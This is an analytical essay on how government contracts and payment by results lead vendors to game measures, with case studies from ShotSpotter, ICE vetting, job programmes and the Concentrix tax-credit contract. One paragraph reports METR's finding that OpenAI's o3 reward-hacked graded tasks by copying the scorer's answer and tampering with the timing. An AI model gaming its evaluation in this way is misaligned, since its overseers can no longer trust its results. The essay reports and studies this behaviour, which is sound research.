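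SoundThinking replied that the NYPD had asked for the extra year, and that it was "wholly incorrect" to suggest that the contract lacked performance standards and penalties. The contract has both, but the penalties are for missed shootings, so this does not answer the complaint about false alarms. The company also said that the NYPD had disproved the audit's statistics. But those statistics came from the NYPD's own tracking records, and the department mainly disputed what the figures meant.

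Two weeks after the refusal, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The renewal kept the 90 percent standard, and the company reported an average monthly "accuracy rate" of 94 percent for 2024. If the company calculated that figure with the contract's formula, the word "accuracy" is misleading. The system was still in use in February 2026, when the NYPD revised its *ShotSpotter Impact & Use Policy* (2026).

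The audit does not show that SoundThinking deliberately inflated its alerts. Between 2022 and the first half of 2023, Manhattan's contract score rose above 90 percent while the citywide confirmation rate fell from 17–20 percent to 8–13 percent. Inflated alerts would produce this pattern, but so would better sensors that pick up fainter gunfire, and the company says it moved and replaced sensors in Harlem to improve detection. The auditors also compared different months in each year, July and September 2022 with January to June 2023, and chose July 2022 because its contract score was especially low. They caution against projecting their results to other months.

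Other evidence counts against padding. In September 2022, another 25 alerts in Manhattan would have spared the company that quarter's credit, but it paid the credit. It may not have known how close it was, since the police supply the count of misses. According to BDS, the confirmation rate was low from the start and stable over nine years, so the standard introduced in 2022 can hardly be the main cause of the low rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because SoundThinking says that all its New York contracts have included penalties for poor performance.

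Comparing the share of recordings that reviewers passed on to the police before and after March 2022 would provide better evidence. If that share jumped while the sensors stayed the same, this would suggest that the contract had lowered the threshold.

The company also has reasons outside the New York contract to limit false alarms. Sacramento's police said they stayed with the company in 2025 partly because it has people review alerts, while the only close competitor would have sent them straight from the software. A vendor that scores well also has room to be stricter. In a month with a score of 94 percent, it could drop about two-fifths of its alerts and still pass, if all of those were false. But it would earn nothing by doing so, and any real shooting it dropped by mistake would count against it.

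Chicago, which is replacing its ShotSpotter contract, may repeat the problem. In its tender, the city asks for systems that report incidents within 60 seconds and "with 95% accuracy", according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*. If accuracy means what it seems to mean in New York, a vendor would need 19 alerts, true or false, for every miss, so extra false alarms would raise its score. If it means that 95 percent of alerts must be real gunfire, the vendor would instead have an incentive to send only the alerts it is surest of. *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reports that the city had not awarded the contract by November 18, 2026, when the City Council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award it or explain the delay.

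### A fixed number of leads

A buyer can also demand a minimum number of cases without including any measure of how many the system misses. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) drew up requirements for what it called the Extreme Vetting Initiative, which was to screen foreign visitors and visa applicants. The contractor was to generate "a minimum of 10,000 investigative leads annually" for ICE's field offices. At the time, the responsible unit was reviewing over a million possible violators a year and sending about 8,400 cases to the field, so the minimum required about a fifth more cases.

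ICE wanted much of the work automated. The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump’s “Extreme Vetting” Program* (2017) quotes agency documents that call for a system that would predict whether an applicant intended to commit crimes or terrorism and estimate the probability of the applicant becoming "a positively contributing member of society". IBM, Deloitte and many smaller firms attended an event for interested vendors.

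ICE also required each lead to be accurate and thorough, and its *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Presentation* (2017) calls for automation with no loss of data quality. But the requirements set no limit on the share of leads that could be groundless, and 10,000 is the only figure they give for the contractor's output. In ICE's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017), a vendor asked how many applications the government processed before forwarding the 10,000, and ICE answered that it was over 1.5 million records a year.

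Suppose the system screens a million people, 100 of whom are planning a serious crime. Even a perfect model, which ranks those 100 above everybody else, must supply another 9,900 names to meet a quota of 10,000. Its precision is 100 out of 10,000, or 1 percent. In general, if the number of true cases *K* is smaller than the quota *Q*, precision cannot exceed *K*/*Q*.

| True cases in a million people | Highest possible precision | Fewest people wrongly referred |
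|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9,000 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 |

Precision tends to be low for rare cases even without a quota, but a quota prevents a better model from raising it. Suppose a vendor improves its model so that it wrongly flags only one in 10,000 innocent people and still catches 90 of the 100 true cases. The model flags about 190 people, nearly half of them true cases. To meet the quota, the vendor must then lower the threshold until the model flags another 9,810 people, at most ten of whom are true cases.

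The people who fill those places are unlikely to be a random selection. Inkstick, an online magazine, warned that with so little data on actual terrorists, a model might treat poverty, nationality or ethnicity as signs of danger. Such a model would refer more people because of these signs alone if the threshold were lower.

The arithmetic depends on what counts as a true case. Much of the ICE unit's work concerned people who had overstayed their visas or otherwise broken their terms. If a lead on any such violation counted, there could easily have been more than 10,000 true cases a year, and the contractor could have met the minimum without sending any false ones. The minimum might instead have encouraged the contractor to send whichever violations were easiest to document. The quota would be hard to defend if ICE meant it to consist of predictions of terrorism.

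In November 2017, 54 scientists and engineers wrote to the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, to oppose the plan. They said that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of the traits in question (The Next Web, 2017). They objected to predicting these traits at all, with or without a quota.

ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement in May 2018. According to Privacy International's *Multiple US agencies cooperate to intensively vet immigrants*, the official reason was that the technology to automate vetting did not yet exist. Opponents had also been pressing for the change, and Sharma (2019) describes the department as backing away amid widespread outrage. Both explanations may be true, since the experts had publicly told the department that the system would not work. That August, the department awarded General Dynamics a $113 million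 contract that relied on human staff. The 2017 requirements therefore show what a buyer was willing to ask for, but not how a vendor would have tuned a model to meet them.

### A fixed share of cases

The minimum can also be a percentage. Some British councils have used risk scores to decide how much evidence people claiming housing benefit must supply, with more checks on claims rated high risk. Suppose a council receives 10,000 claims a year and its contract requires the software to rate 20 percent of them high risk.

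If 5 percent of 10,000 claims contain an error, 500 claims are wrong but the system still rates 2,000 as high risk. Precision can't exceed 25 percent, and at least 1,500 people with correct claims face extra checks. If the council then improves its forms and halves the errors, the maximum precision falls to 12.5 percent. If 30 percent of claims are wrong, at least 1,000 wrong claims fall outside the high-risk group. A "high risk" rating in such a system means only that a claim ranks in the top fifth, so the same rating could reflect very different chances of error in two neighbouring councils.

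One advantage of a fixed share over the New York formula is that the vendor cannot improve its result by flagging more claims. With exactly 2,000 claims rated high risk, precision is the number of wrong claims among them divided by 2,000, and recall is the same number divided by all the wrong claims. Both rise or fall together, so the vendor can improve them only by ranking the claims more accurately. The council also knows how much work its staff will have.

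It can keep most of this benefit by making the 20 percent a maximum. Staff would then check the highest-scoring claims first and stop when the next one isn't worth checking. An exact share is useful for comparing bids, because every vendor has to pick the same number of cases from the same test file.

### When a minimum makes sense

A minimum level of detection is easiest to defend when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. If missing a shooting is 50 times as harmful as sending officers out for nothing, then by the threshold formula given earlier, an alert is worth sending once the probability of a shooting reaches about 2 percent. A buyer could then reasonably accept a system whose alerts are mostly false.

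In June 2023, 33 of the confirmed shootings in New York had no 911 call, so the police might not have known of them without ShotSpotter. The 427 hours spent on alerts that officers did not confirm come to about 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings. For the other confirmed shootings, the benefit was mostly speed. Officers arrived on average 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after a ShotSpotter alert than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire. The NYPD argues that the real gap is larger, because people hesitate before they call.

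Thirteen hours of police time may be worth spending to find a shooting that nobody reported, particularly if someone is bleeding in the street. But counting only police time leaves out the effect of false alarms on residents, who find armed officers on their block expecting a gunman. BDS calculates that Black New Yorkers live in precincts with 93 percent more unconfirmed alerts than the city average. The auditors found that the NYPD had generally placed sensors where shootings were most common. That is a reasonable basis for coverage, but it means that the people who live with the most gunfire also get most of the false alarms.

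The harm from missing a case, however great, does not justify a quota of leads. In the example with 100 true cases, the perfect model's 101st lead must be false, so investigating that person prevents no harm. A buyer worried about missed cases should ask for high recall or a low threshold and let the number of flags vary with the number of real cases.

For the minimum to measure recall, only true cases can appear on the top line. New York could replace *P* in its formula with *C*, the number of alerts that police confirm as shootings:

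score = *C* / (*C* + *M* + *N*)

A false alarm would then add nothing. The city would need to set a new target, because 90 percent under the old formula is a poor guide to what the system can achieve under this one. It would also have to count later confirmations, or the vendor would get no credit for real gunfire that took detectives a week to prove.

The corrected formula still gives the vendor no reason to withhold a doubtful alert, so the contract needs a separate limit on false alarms. Kansas's tender for gun-detection software paired its 90 percent minimum with a 5 percent limit on false positives. For ShotSpotter, a limit based on unconfirmed alerts would penalize the company for real shots that left no trace. A charge for each unfounded alert would be fairer, but it would have applied to only 47 of 940 alerts in June 2023, and NYPD officers would decide which alerts were unfounded.

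Most of all, the buyer needs a way to find misses that does not depend on people noticing them. Otherwise a vendor may look good only because nobody reports the cases its system misses. The police could fire test rounds at times and places unknown to the vendor and count how many produce an alert. A benefits agency could check a random sample of the claims rated low risk.

The first version of a minimum will probably be wrong in some way, so the buyer also needs the power to change it. When ICE again sought data analysis, lead development and predictive models, its *Statement of Objectives* (2025) reserved the government's right to modify performance standards and metrics during the contract. By the time New York renewed its contract, it had more than two years of scores and police records to learn from, and it kept the 90 percent standard.

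## Gaming under payment by results: theory and evidence from job and family programmes

Payment by results makes some or all of a vendor's income depend on a measured outcome. New York's ShotSpotter contract only penalises scores below a minimum, but payment by results can reward every further gain, so the vendor has a reason to keep raising its score. Governments bought services this way long before they bought AI, and much of the research on how suppliers respond concerns programmes that help unemployed people find work.

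### Effort follows the paid measure

The standard theory comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991), which starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay might make teachers work harder, or it might make them drop creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the test covers. The paper proves that when tasks compete for a worker's attention, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if one of the tasks can be measured well. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for the others.

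Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version that shows how much a bad measure costs. A vendor divides its work between two activities, with efforts *a*₁ and *a*₂. Leaving out random noise, the value to the buyer and the paid measure are

value = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂

measure = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂

The buyer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of the measure, and the effort costs the vendor ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²). The vendor does best by choosing *a*₁ = *b*·*g*₁ and *a*₂ = *b*·*g*₂. As with points in a tender, it splits its effort in proportion to *g*₁ and *g*₂, whatever the buyer values. Raising *b* makes the vendor work harder but doesn't change this split.

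The bonus that produces the largest net gain (value minus the cost of effort) is

*b* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²) = (|*f*| / |*g*|) · cos *θ*

where |*f*| and |*g*| are the lengths of the two vectors and *θ* is the angle between them. With that bonus, the net gain is ½|*f*|² · cos² *θ*. A perfectly aligned measure would give ½|*f*|², so cos² *θ* is the share of the possible gain that survives.

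George Baker proposed this angle as a measure of distortion in 2002. Kaarbøe and Olsen's *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (2006) adopts it. Baker's earlier *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that paying a supplier for something other than the buyer's objective generally gives it the wrong incentives, even if it doesn't mind risk.

Suppose two activities are equally valuable to a job programme, training the people already enrolled and recruiting people who are hard to place, so *f* = (1, 1). If the contract pays for the number of trainees who find jobs, and hard-to-place recruits rarely do, recruiting them adds nothing to the measure and *g* = (1, 0). If the contract pays for the percentage who find jobs, recruiting them lowers the percentage, and *g* might be (1, −0.5).

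| | Ideal | *g* = (1, 0), best bonus of 1 | *g* = (1, −0.5), best bonus of 0.4 | *g* = (1, −0.5), bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on training | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Effort on recruiting | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Paid measure | – | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Value to the buyer | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of effort | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.625 |
| Net gain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.125 |

The angle is 45 degrees with *g* = (1, 0), which leaves half of the possible gain, and about 72 degrees with *g* = (1, −0.5), which leaves a tenth. Negative effort on recruiting means the vendor spends time turning away hard-to-place people. If the buyer keeps the bonus at 1, the measure reaches its highest value in the table, but the programme does more harm than good.

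Gibbons also draws on Baker's work to warn against choosing a measure because it correlates with the outcome the buyer wants. For example, job placements and long-term earnings both rise in a boom, so they may correlate closely even if the work that raises placements doesn't raise earnings. The correlation may also weaken once payment depends on the measure.

Removing the bonus does not always stop gaming. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even when scores don't affect their current pay, because good scores suggest talent and lead to raises later. A vendor has a similar incentive if the buyer consults the measure when deciding whether to renew the contract.

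### Timing and selection in American job training

The US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 funded training at more than 600 local centres. Centres that met performance standards received extra money for their budgets. The main standards covered the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme, their hourly wage and the cost of each placement. Later standards also covered employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks after leaving. Congress wanted training to raise people's earnings, but these measures recorded how well trainees were doing without isolating how much the training had helped them.

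A centre had up to 90 days after training ended to record a trainee as having left, so it could record people with jobs at once and wait in case the others found work. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) reports that this choice of date alone raised the measured employment rate in the centres studied from 47.0 to 58.3 percent.

Centres could also game the standard at the end of the budget year by choosing when to record trainees who had finished without finding work. Suppose the standard requires 60 percent of recorded leavers to be employed, and a centre has recorded 100 leavers, 66 of them employed. It also has 30 trainees who have finished but not found work. It can record ten of them and still have 66 employed out of 110, exactly 60 percent, so it holds the other 20 until next year. If only 50 of its 100 leavers had jobs, it would miss the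 standard anyway and would do best to record all 30 at once, so that they don't count against it next year. The centres' records broadly fit this pattern. At the end of the year, centres recorded unemployed trainees sooner when they were far above the standard or below it.

Centres could also choose whom to count. In a review of the research, Barnow and Smith describe how some centres helped people look for work without enrolling them, then enrolled those who found a job and recorded them as successes. The National JTPA Study, a randomised experiment at 16 centres, produced some evidence of how common this was. Interviewers at 12 of the centres spoke to people who had been accepted but never formally enrolled, and 53 percent had received services. In 1992 the Department of Labor changed the rules so that enrolment began once a person had been assessed.

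Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that moving dates around damaged the programme itself. Trainees' earnings rose less at centres that delayed more. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the budget year, and people trained in June gained less. If centres had only moved dates, the harm would have been small, because the department could have discounted the figures.

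Barnow and Smith call the apparent cost "surprisingly large", but it is less certain than the shift in dates because centres were not randomly assigned to game or not. A badly run centre might both delay its paperwork and train people poorly.

The experiment allowed a firmer test of whether the paid measures tracked the programme's aim. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) divided participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and recent work. For each group, they compared the paid measures with the difference in later earnings between people offered training and those refused it.

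The relationship between trainees' outcomes on leaving and their gains from training was consistently weak and often negative. Among women, groups whose members earned $1 an hour more on leaving gained about $578 less from training over 18 months. That estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and wages explained only 8 percent of the variation in gains between groups. Among men, groups with higher employment on leaving had larger earnings gains at 18 months but smaller employment gains at 30 months.

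Critics of the programme worried most about creaming, which means serving the people most likely to succeed. Here the same study is reassuring, at least about efficiency. Assuming that training did not change people's ranking by earnings, women from the 20th to the 90th percentile all gained roughly $800 over 18 months. Choosing the more employable among them would have cost little. Nor did caseworkers seem able to tell who would benefit, so their preferences probably bore little relation to the gains either way. (It may still be unfair to turn away the people who most need help, even if the average gain does not fall.)

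The government tried to fix the measures, with mixed results. When it began counting jobs three months after people left, some centres offered leavers child care, transport and clothing allowances until the third month. Managers reported that they stopped contacting leavers after that. The government also dropped its unpopular cost measure because it seemed to discourage longer training. But the measure had also steered centres away from classroom vocational training, the least effective of the main types. Once it was gone, centres offered more of this training, so earnings gains fell.

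### Different fees for different people

A buyer can try to prevent creaming by paying more for people who are harder to help. Suppose a company has 100 places and earns £1,000 for each person who finds work.

| | Job-ready people | Hard-to-place people |
|---|---|---|
| Would find work without help | 80% | 20% |
| Find work with help | 85% | 45% |
| Fees for 100 places | £85,000 | £45,000 |
| Extra people in work | 5 | 25 |

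The company earns nearly twice as much by filling its places with people who hardly need its help. Paying about £1,890 for each hard-to-place person who finds work would make the two groups equally profitable, assuming they cost the same to serve. But some people in the hard-to-place group will have better prospects than others, and the company can still pick them.

In the United States, Courty, Kim and Marschke, in *Curbing Creamskimming*, found that caseworkers enrolled more people from a group when its members became more valuable to the centre's score. They conclude that such incentives reduce creaming between groups but still allow it within them.

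The British government tried differential fees on a large scale in the Work Programme, which began in 2011. It sorted participants into nine payment groups, mainly by the benefit they claimed. A contractor could earn up to about £3,800 for a jobseeker aged 18 to 24 and about £13,700 for someone who had moved off long-term incapacity benefit. Most of the money depended on the person finding a job and keeping it.

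Newton and colleagues, who interviewed staff and participants for the official evaluation, reported in 2012 that creaming and parking (accepting hard cases but giving them little help) were both happening despite the higher fees. Benefit categories predicted people's prospects poorly, so advisers could judge job-readiness for themselves and concentrate on the people closest to work.

The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) found that contractors planned to spend £630 on each participant in the harder-to-help groups, down from £1,360 in their bids. This is consistent with parking, but contractors had also cut spending on other participants, so they may have been short of money. Overall, after a poor start, the programme was getting people into work at about the same rate as its predecessors.

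The audit also found a flaw in the contracts that could raise incentive payments without any gaming by providers. The government based these payments on the number of jobs found in a year divided by the number of people referred that year, but many of those jobs went to people referred earlier. If 1,000 people are referred each year and 250 of them find work a year later, the measure is 25 percent. If referrals then halve, the measure rises to 50 percent for a year, even though nobody's chances of finding work have changed. The government expected to pay £31 million in incentives in 2014–15, but an accurate measure would have justified about £6 million.

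The Netherlands provides a better test of how the strength of the incentive matters. Between 2002 and 2005, its benefit administration moved some contracts from partial to full payment by results, under which companies earned nothing for a person who did not find work. The administration set these terms before companies bid. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, compared changes in outcomes between the types of worker whose contracts moved and those whose contracts stayed the same.

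| Effect of full payment by results, in percentage points | All groups | Groups under 50 people | Disability claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a job | +2.1 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Found a job lasting 6 to 12 months | +2.8 | +1.5 | +3.3 |
| Found a job lasting over 12 months | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| Sent back by the company | +0.6 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Did not start the programme | +2.2 | +5.1 | +5.5 |

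Full payment by results increased placements, but only in shorter jobs. Companies sent back few people overall, about one extra person for every eight groups of average size. They risked losing future contracts if they sent back too many, so they had reason to be careful. Selection was stronger among disability claimants and in small groups, where a few failures could leave a company with no income. The larger effect was on the number of people who never started. Some may have chosen not to start, and companies may have quietly discouraged others.

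Koning and Heinrich found no clear evidence of parking. If companies had concentrated on their best prospects, the people who found work should have found it sooner, but the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance. The test is indirect, since nobody recorded how much time companies spent on each person.

### Near-total success in Troubled Families

England's Troubled Families programme shows how much a paid measure can differ from a programme's effect. From 2012, the government paid councils up to £4,000 for each family they "turned around". It paid part of the money in advance and the rest when the family met the criteria. A family could count as turned around if its children were attending school and its crime and antisocial behaviour had fallen, or if an adult had moved off benefits into lasting work. By May 2015, councils had claimed success with 116,654 of 117,910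 families, or 99 percent.

The independent evaluation, published in October 2016, compared families in the programme with similar families outside it. It found no consistent evidence of a significant effect on employment, benefit claims, school attendance, crime or child welfare a year or more after families joined.

Both findings can be true because councils tended to identify families when things were going badly, and some of those families would have improved without help. Suppose a council has a target of 100 families, 250 families in its area qualify, and 40 percent of them would meet the success criteria without help. The council could reach its target by finding those 100 families in its records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee heard in 2016 that some councils had claimed for families they identified by matching data. The share of the 99 percent that came from such claims is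 unknown.

The evaluation may have missed real effects, because councils' data were patchy and effects may have taken longer to appear. A later phase, which also paid partly by results, did better. Its evaluation reported in 2019 that 1.7 percent of children in the programme were in care about two years after joining, compared with 2.5 percent in a matched group. A family programme can therefore work under payment by results, but a success rate without a comparison group is weak evidence that it does.

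### Where paying for results worked

Rewards usually raise the outcome they are attached to. Barnow and Smith describe Carolyn Heinrich's study of one Illinois job-training agency. She found that contracts with performance incentives led to much better wages and employment, and that the gains lasted up to a year after people left the programme. Another study they cite found that performance-based contracts increased services to minority groups, contrary to the researchers' expectations, and had no effect on services to welfare recipients or older workers.

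Payment by results works especially well when the paid measure covers most of the job. Gibbons cites a company that began paying workers for each car windscreen they installed. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the job attracted faster workers. Installing a windscreen is a narrow task that an employer can easily inspect. Similarly, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that short-term measures of job training predicted long-term gains best in a programme that trained women on welfare for one occupation, home health care.

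Research may also give a lopsided picture of gaming. Manipulation of dates is easy to detect because it leaves records and serves no other purpose. Researchers can rarely prove that creaming did harm, because they would need to know how much the rejected people would have gained. The best-documented tactics may therefore be the less harmful ones, and a lack of evidence for the others is only weakly reassuring.

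### From caseworkers to models

Each of these tactics has a counterpart in a purchased AI system. For example, the benefits agency that wants fewer wrong payments might pay its vendor a fee for every error found.

| Tactic | In a job programme | In a model that looks for wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Creaming | Enrol people who will find work anyway | Rank small, easily documented errors first |
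| Parking | Accept hard cases but give them little help | Give complicated cases low scores, so that nobody reviews them |
| Timing | Wait for a trainee to find a job before recording the result | Count an error as found before the claimant can appeal |
| Relabelling | Enrol someone only after they find a job | Count a withdrawn claim as an error found |

A vendor could do the last two with a spreadsheet. Machine learning makes the most difference to creaming and parking, because both depend on ranking cases, which is what the model is built to do. Caseworkers rely on impressions and, if the American evidence is a guide, can't predict who will benefit. A model can estimate overnight how likely each of a million cases is to earn the vendor a fee.

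An AI system can cream without anybody intending it. In the job example, a vendor that trains a model on whether past participants found work will get one that ranks job-ready people first, because they have an 85 percent chance of finding work, against 45 percent for the others. Ranking people by how much the programme would help them reverses the order, because it raises job-ready people's chances by 5 points and the others' by 25. But no single record shows that gain, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same person without help. Even an experiment with thousands of participants left the JTPA researchers unsure which groups benefited most. The paid outcome, by contrast, is in the billing records, so a vendor may train on it just because it is available.

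Training also changes how a vendor discovers tactics. In the JTPA, local staff learned through daily work how to influence the figures, while the officials who designed the measures were too far from that work to foresee the staff's tactics. A training procedure searches from the start for whatever raises its target. If one office closes cases quickly and so generates more fees, the model may learn to favour that office's cases before any employee notices the pattern.

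A bonus becomes less useful when gaming gets cheaper, even if the measure stays the same. Suppose a vendor can raise the measure either by useful work or by gaming that is worth nothing to the buyer, so that *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1). If the two are equally costly, the best bonus is 0.5 and the net gain is 0.25, half the gain possible with a perfect measure. If automation cuts the cost of gaming to a quarter, the vendor does four times as much gaming as useful work. The best bonus falls to 0.2 and the net gain to 0.1.

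Automation can also make this kind of selection easier for the buyer to detect. A caseworker who discourages somebody from enrolling may leave no trace, which is why Koning and Heinrich could not tell whether people who failed to start had been discouraged. An agency with access to a model can run the same case through it twice, with one detail altered, and see whether its ranking changes.

A contract cannot list every tactic in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this problem with that of specifying what an AI system should do. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, meaning that they do not state the right behaviour for every situation. A reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training, is incomplete in the same way when it leaves out things that people value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield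 argue that human contracts work as well as they do because people fill the gaps using law, custom and shared expectations, and they propose research on building AI that can do the same.

A job adviser knows that the programme exists to help people, even if the contract mentions only placements. The adviser may or may not act on that knowledge. A model that ranks claimants has only its training data and target, so its rankings will not reflect the programme's purpose unless somebody builds it in.

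A government that buys a trained model relies on two incomplete specifications, its contract with the vendor and the vendor's training target. Their errors can add up. Suppose the agency values two activities equally, *f* = (1, 1), the contract pays only for the first, *g* = (1, 0), and the vendor trains on a proxy that rewards the first and penalises the second equally, (1, −1). The contract is 45 degrees from the agency's aim and the proxy is another 45 degrees from the contract, so the proxy is 90 degrees from the aim and following it produces no value. The errors could also offset each other if the vendor happened to train on a target closer to the agency's aim than the contract is.

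Recent language models can exploit the systems that grade them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), where it gave OpenAI's o3 model programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own and interfered with the timing. METR found such behaviour in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) on one set of tasks, and in under 1 percent of attempts on a larger and more varied set. The model could generally see the scoring code in the first set, which may explain much of the gap.

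These tests used a general-purpose model with no payment at stake, and the results apply most directly to AI agents that can write code or act on an agency's records. A conventional model that scores benefit claims can only learn patterns in its training data and cannot search for the answers to its test, so any gaming comes through the vendor's choice of data, target and threshold.

Job centres and laboratory tests offer only indirect evidence of how vendors make those choices when their income depends on the result. More direct evidence has to come from contracts that pay a company for the decisions it influences, such as Concentrix's work on British tax credits or the WISeR pilot in Medicare.

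## Commission on errors found: the British tax-credit contract

Between 2014 and 2016, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, paid the company Concentrix a percentage of the savings from correcting tax credits, a benefit that then supported about 4.4 million low-income families. Concentrix matched claims against outside data to find suspicious ones, and its staff decided whether to amend or stop each award. Such a contract gives a company a stronger incentive to stop awards when wrong decisions cost it less.

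### How commission sets a threshold

Suppose a vendor earns a fee *b* for every flag, here a decision that a claim is wrong, and spends *k* on processing it. If the flag is wrong, a reviewer reverses it with probability *a*. The vendor then loses the fee (a clawback) and pays a penalty *c*. Assume that reviewers never reverse a correct flag. If *p* is the probability that the flag is right, the vendor's expected profit is

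profit = *b* − *k* − (1 − *p*) · *a* · (*b* + *c*)

Flagging therefore pays whenever

*b* − *k* > (1 − *p*) · *a* · (*b* + *c*)

which puts the vendor's threshold at

*t* = 1 − (*b* − *k*) / [*a* · (*b* + *c*)]

or at zero, if that expression is negative.

If the contract has a clawback but no penalty (*c* = 0), the threshold rises above zero only when *a* exceeds 1 − *k*/*b*. With a fee of £100 and a processing cost of £10, reviewers would have to reverse more than 90 percent of wrong flags before the vendor had any reason not to flag a claim. Even if they reversed every one, the threshold would be only 0.1, because the vendor would lose only the £10 processing cost on each wrong flag.

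A buyer might reasonably want a much higher threshold. If wrongly stopping a family's benefit does four times as much harm as paying a wrong claim, the formula for weighing false positives against false negatives gives 0.8. When reviewers reverse 30 percent of wrong flags, the vendor will use that threshold only if the penalty is £1,400, or 14 times the fee.

| Share of wrong flags reversed | Threshold with clawback only | Threshold with a £400 penalty | Penalty needed for a threshold of 0.8 |
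|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.40 | £1,400 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.64 | £800 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.80 | £400 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.82 | £350 |

These amounts are illustrative and come from no actual contract.

If the contract pays the vendor a percentage of the savings, the fee grows with the award. If the penalty stays at £1,400 but the fee is £500, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.14. The vendor would need the least evidence to stop the largest awards, which in a means-tested benefit generally go to the families in greatest need. A penalty always set at 14 times the fee would largely avoid this.

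### What HMRC bought

HMRC lost £2.3 billion, or 8.1 percent of tax credits, to mistaken and fraudulent claims in 2010–11, according to *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. In 2013, HMRC estimated that it would need more than 1,000 extra staff to cut losses to its target of 5.5 percent. It looked to private companies for the extra capacity and for new ways of using data.

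HMRC tried the idea that year with the company Transactis. HMRC selected 50,000 claims that looked risky, and Transactis picked 16,569 to investigate and recommended stopping or amending 8,852 awards. HMRC's evaluation put the accuracy of these decisions at 70 percent. A separate contractor, which dealt with claimants, answered only 68 percent of their calls.

The pilot covered only claims involving children and childcare, and it missed part of the summer renewals season, when HMRC does most of its checking. HMRC also paid Transactis a fixed fee for the pilot, so it provided no evidence about how a company would behave if paid by commission. HMRC chose commission for the full contract, with the support of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, because it wanted the supplier to carry the financial risk.

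Concentrix signed a three-year contract in May 2014 and started work that November. HMRC made the first selection of cases. Each year it checked a representative sample of awards for errors, and its analysts looked for characteristics that the incorrect awards shared. It then sent Concentrix the claims with those characteristics. These claims concerned childcare costs, working hours and undeclared partners, where someone claimed as single but lived with a person whose income should have counted.

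Concentrix narrowed down the cases using credit reference data and statistical outliers. A claimant's risk score rose if they claimed to be single but had a joint bank account, or if their childcare costs were unusually high. For the 2016 renewals, HMRC sent about 1.5 million cases, and Concentrix cut them to 324,000. Philip Cassidy, a senior vice president at Concentrix, told the Public Accounts Committee that the undeclared-partner cases fell from 1.1 million to about 139,000 (*Oral evidence*, 2017).

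Two rounds of selection may have done little better than picking awards at random. Cassidy said in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) that the company had expected to find fraud or error in about 21 percent of the 324,000. But about 20 percent of all awards contained some mistake during the year, according to figures that Nick Lodge, a director general at HMRC, gave in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). The comparison is rough, because many mistakes are small and Concentrix looked for only three kinds. Still, a targeted search should find mistakes much more often than a random one.

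### When claimants did not reply

Concentrix wrote to each selected claimant asking for evidence and allowed 30 days for a reply. In renewal cases, the law put the burden of proof on the claimant. If no evidence arrived, Concentrix recorded this on the case and HMRC's system stopped the payment. For checks made at other times of year, HMRC or Concentrix had to show that the award was wrong.

Claimants could also lose their awards if they failed to renew by 31 July, whether or not Concentrix had finished its investigation. HMRC's computers ended those awards automatically.

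The letters about undeclared partners did not name the supposed partner, a policy Concentrix had inherited from HMRC. Claimants had to phone to learn the name, and those who could not get through had to prove that they did not live with a person whose name they did not know.

One claimant, Sarah Broome, told the Work and Pensions Committee that Concentrix had linked her address to a man she had never heard of. She said that after her payments stopped, she posted her tenancy papers and other documents three times and went six weeks without tax credits. Another woman's supposed partner was RS McColl, a chain of shops in Scotland.

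### What the contract rewarded

Concentrix initially earned 3.9 percent of the savings, or 6.9 percent if the savings passed certain levels. In October 2015, HMRC raised the rate to 11 percent. Savings included money recovered and future overpayments prevented. Under the contract, HMRC would pay nothing for decisions that reviewers overturned, a clawback like the one in the formula.

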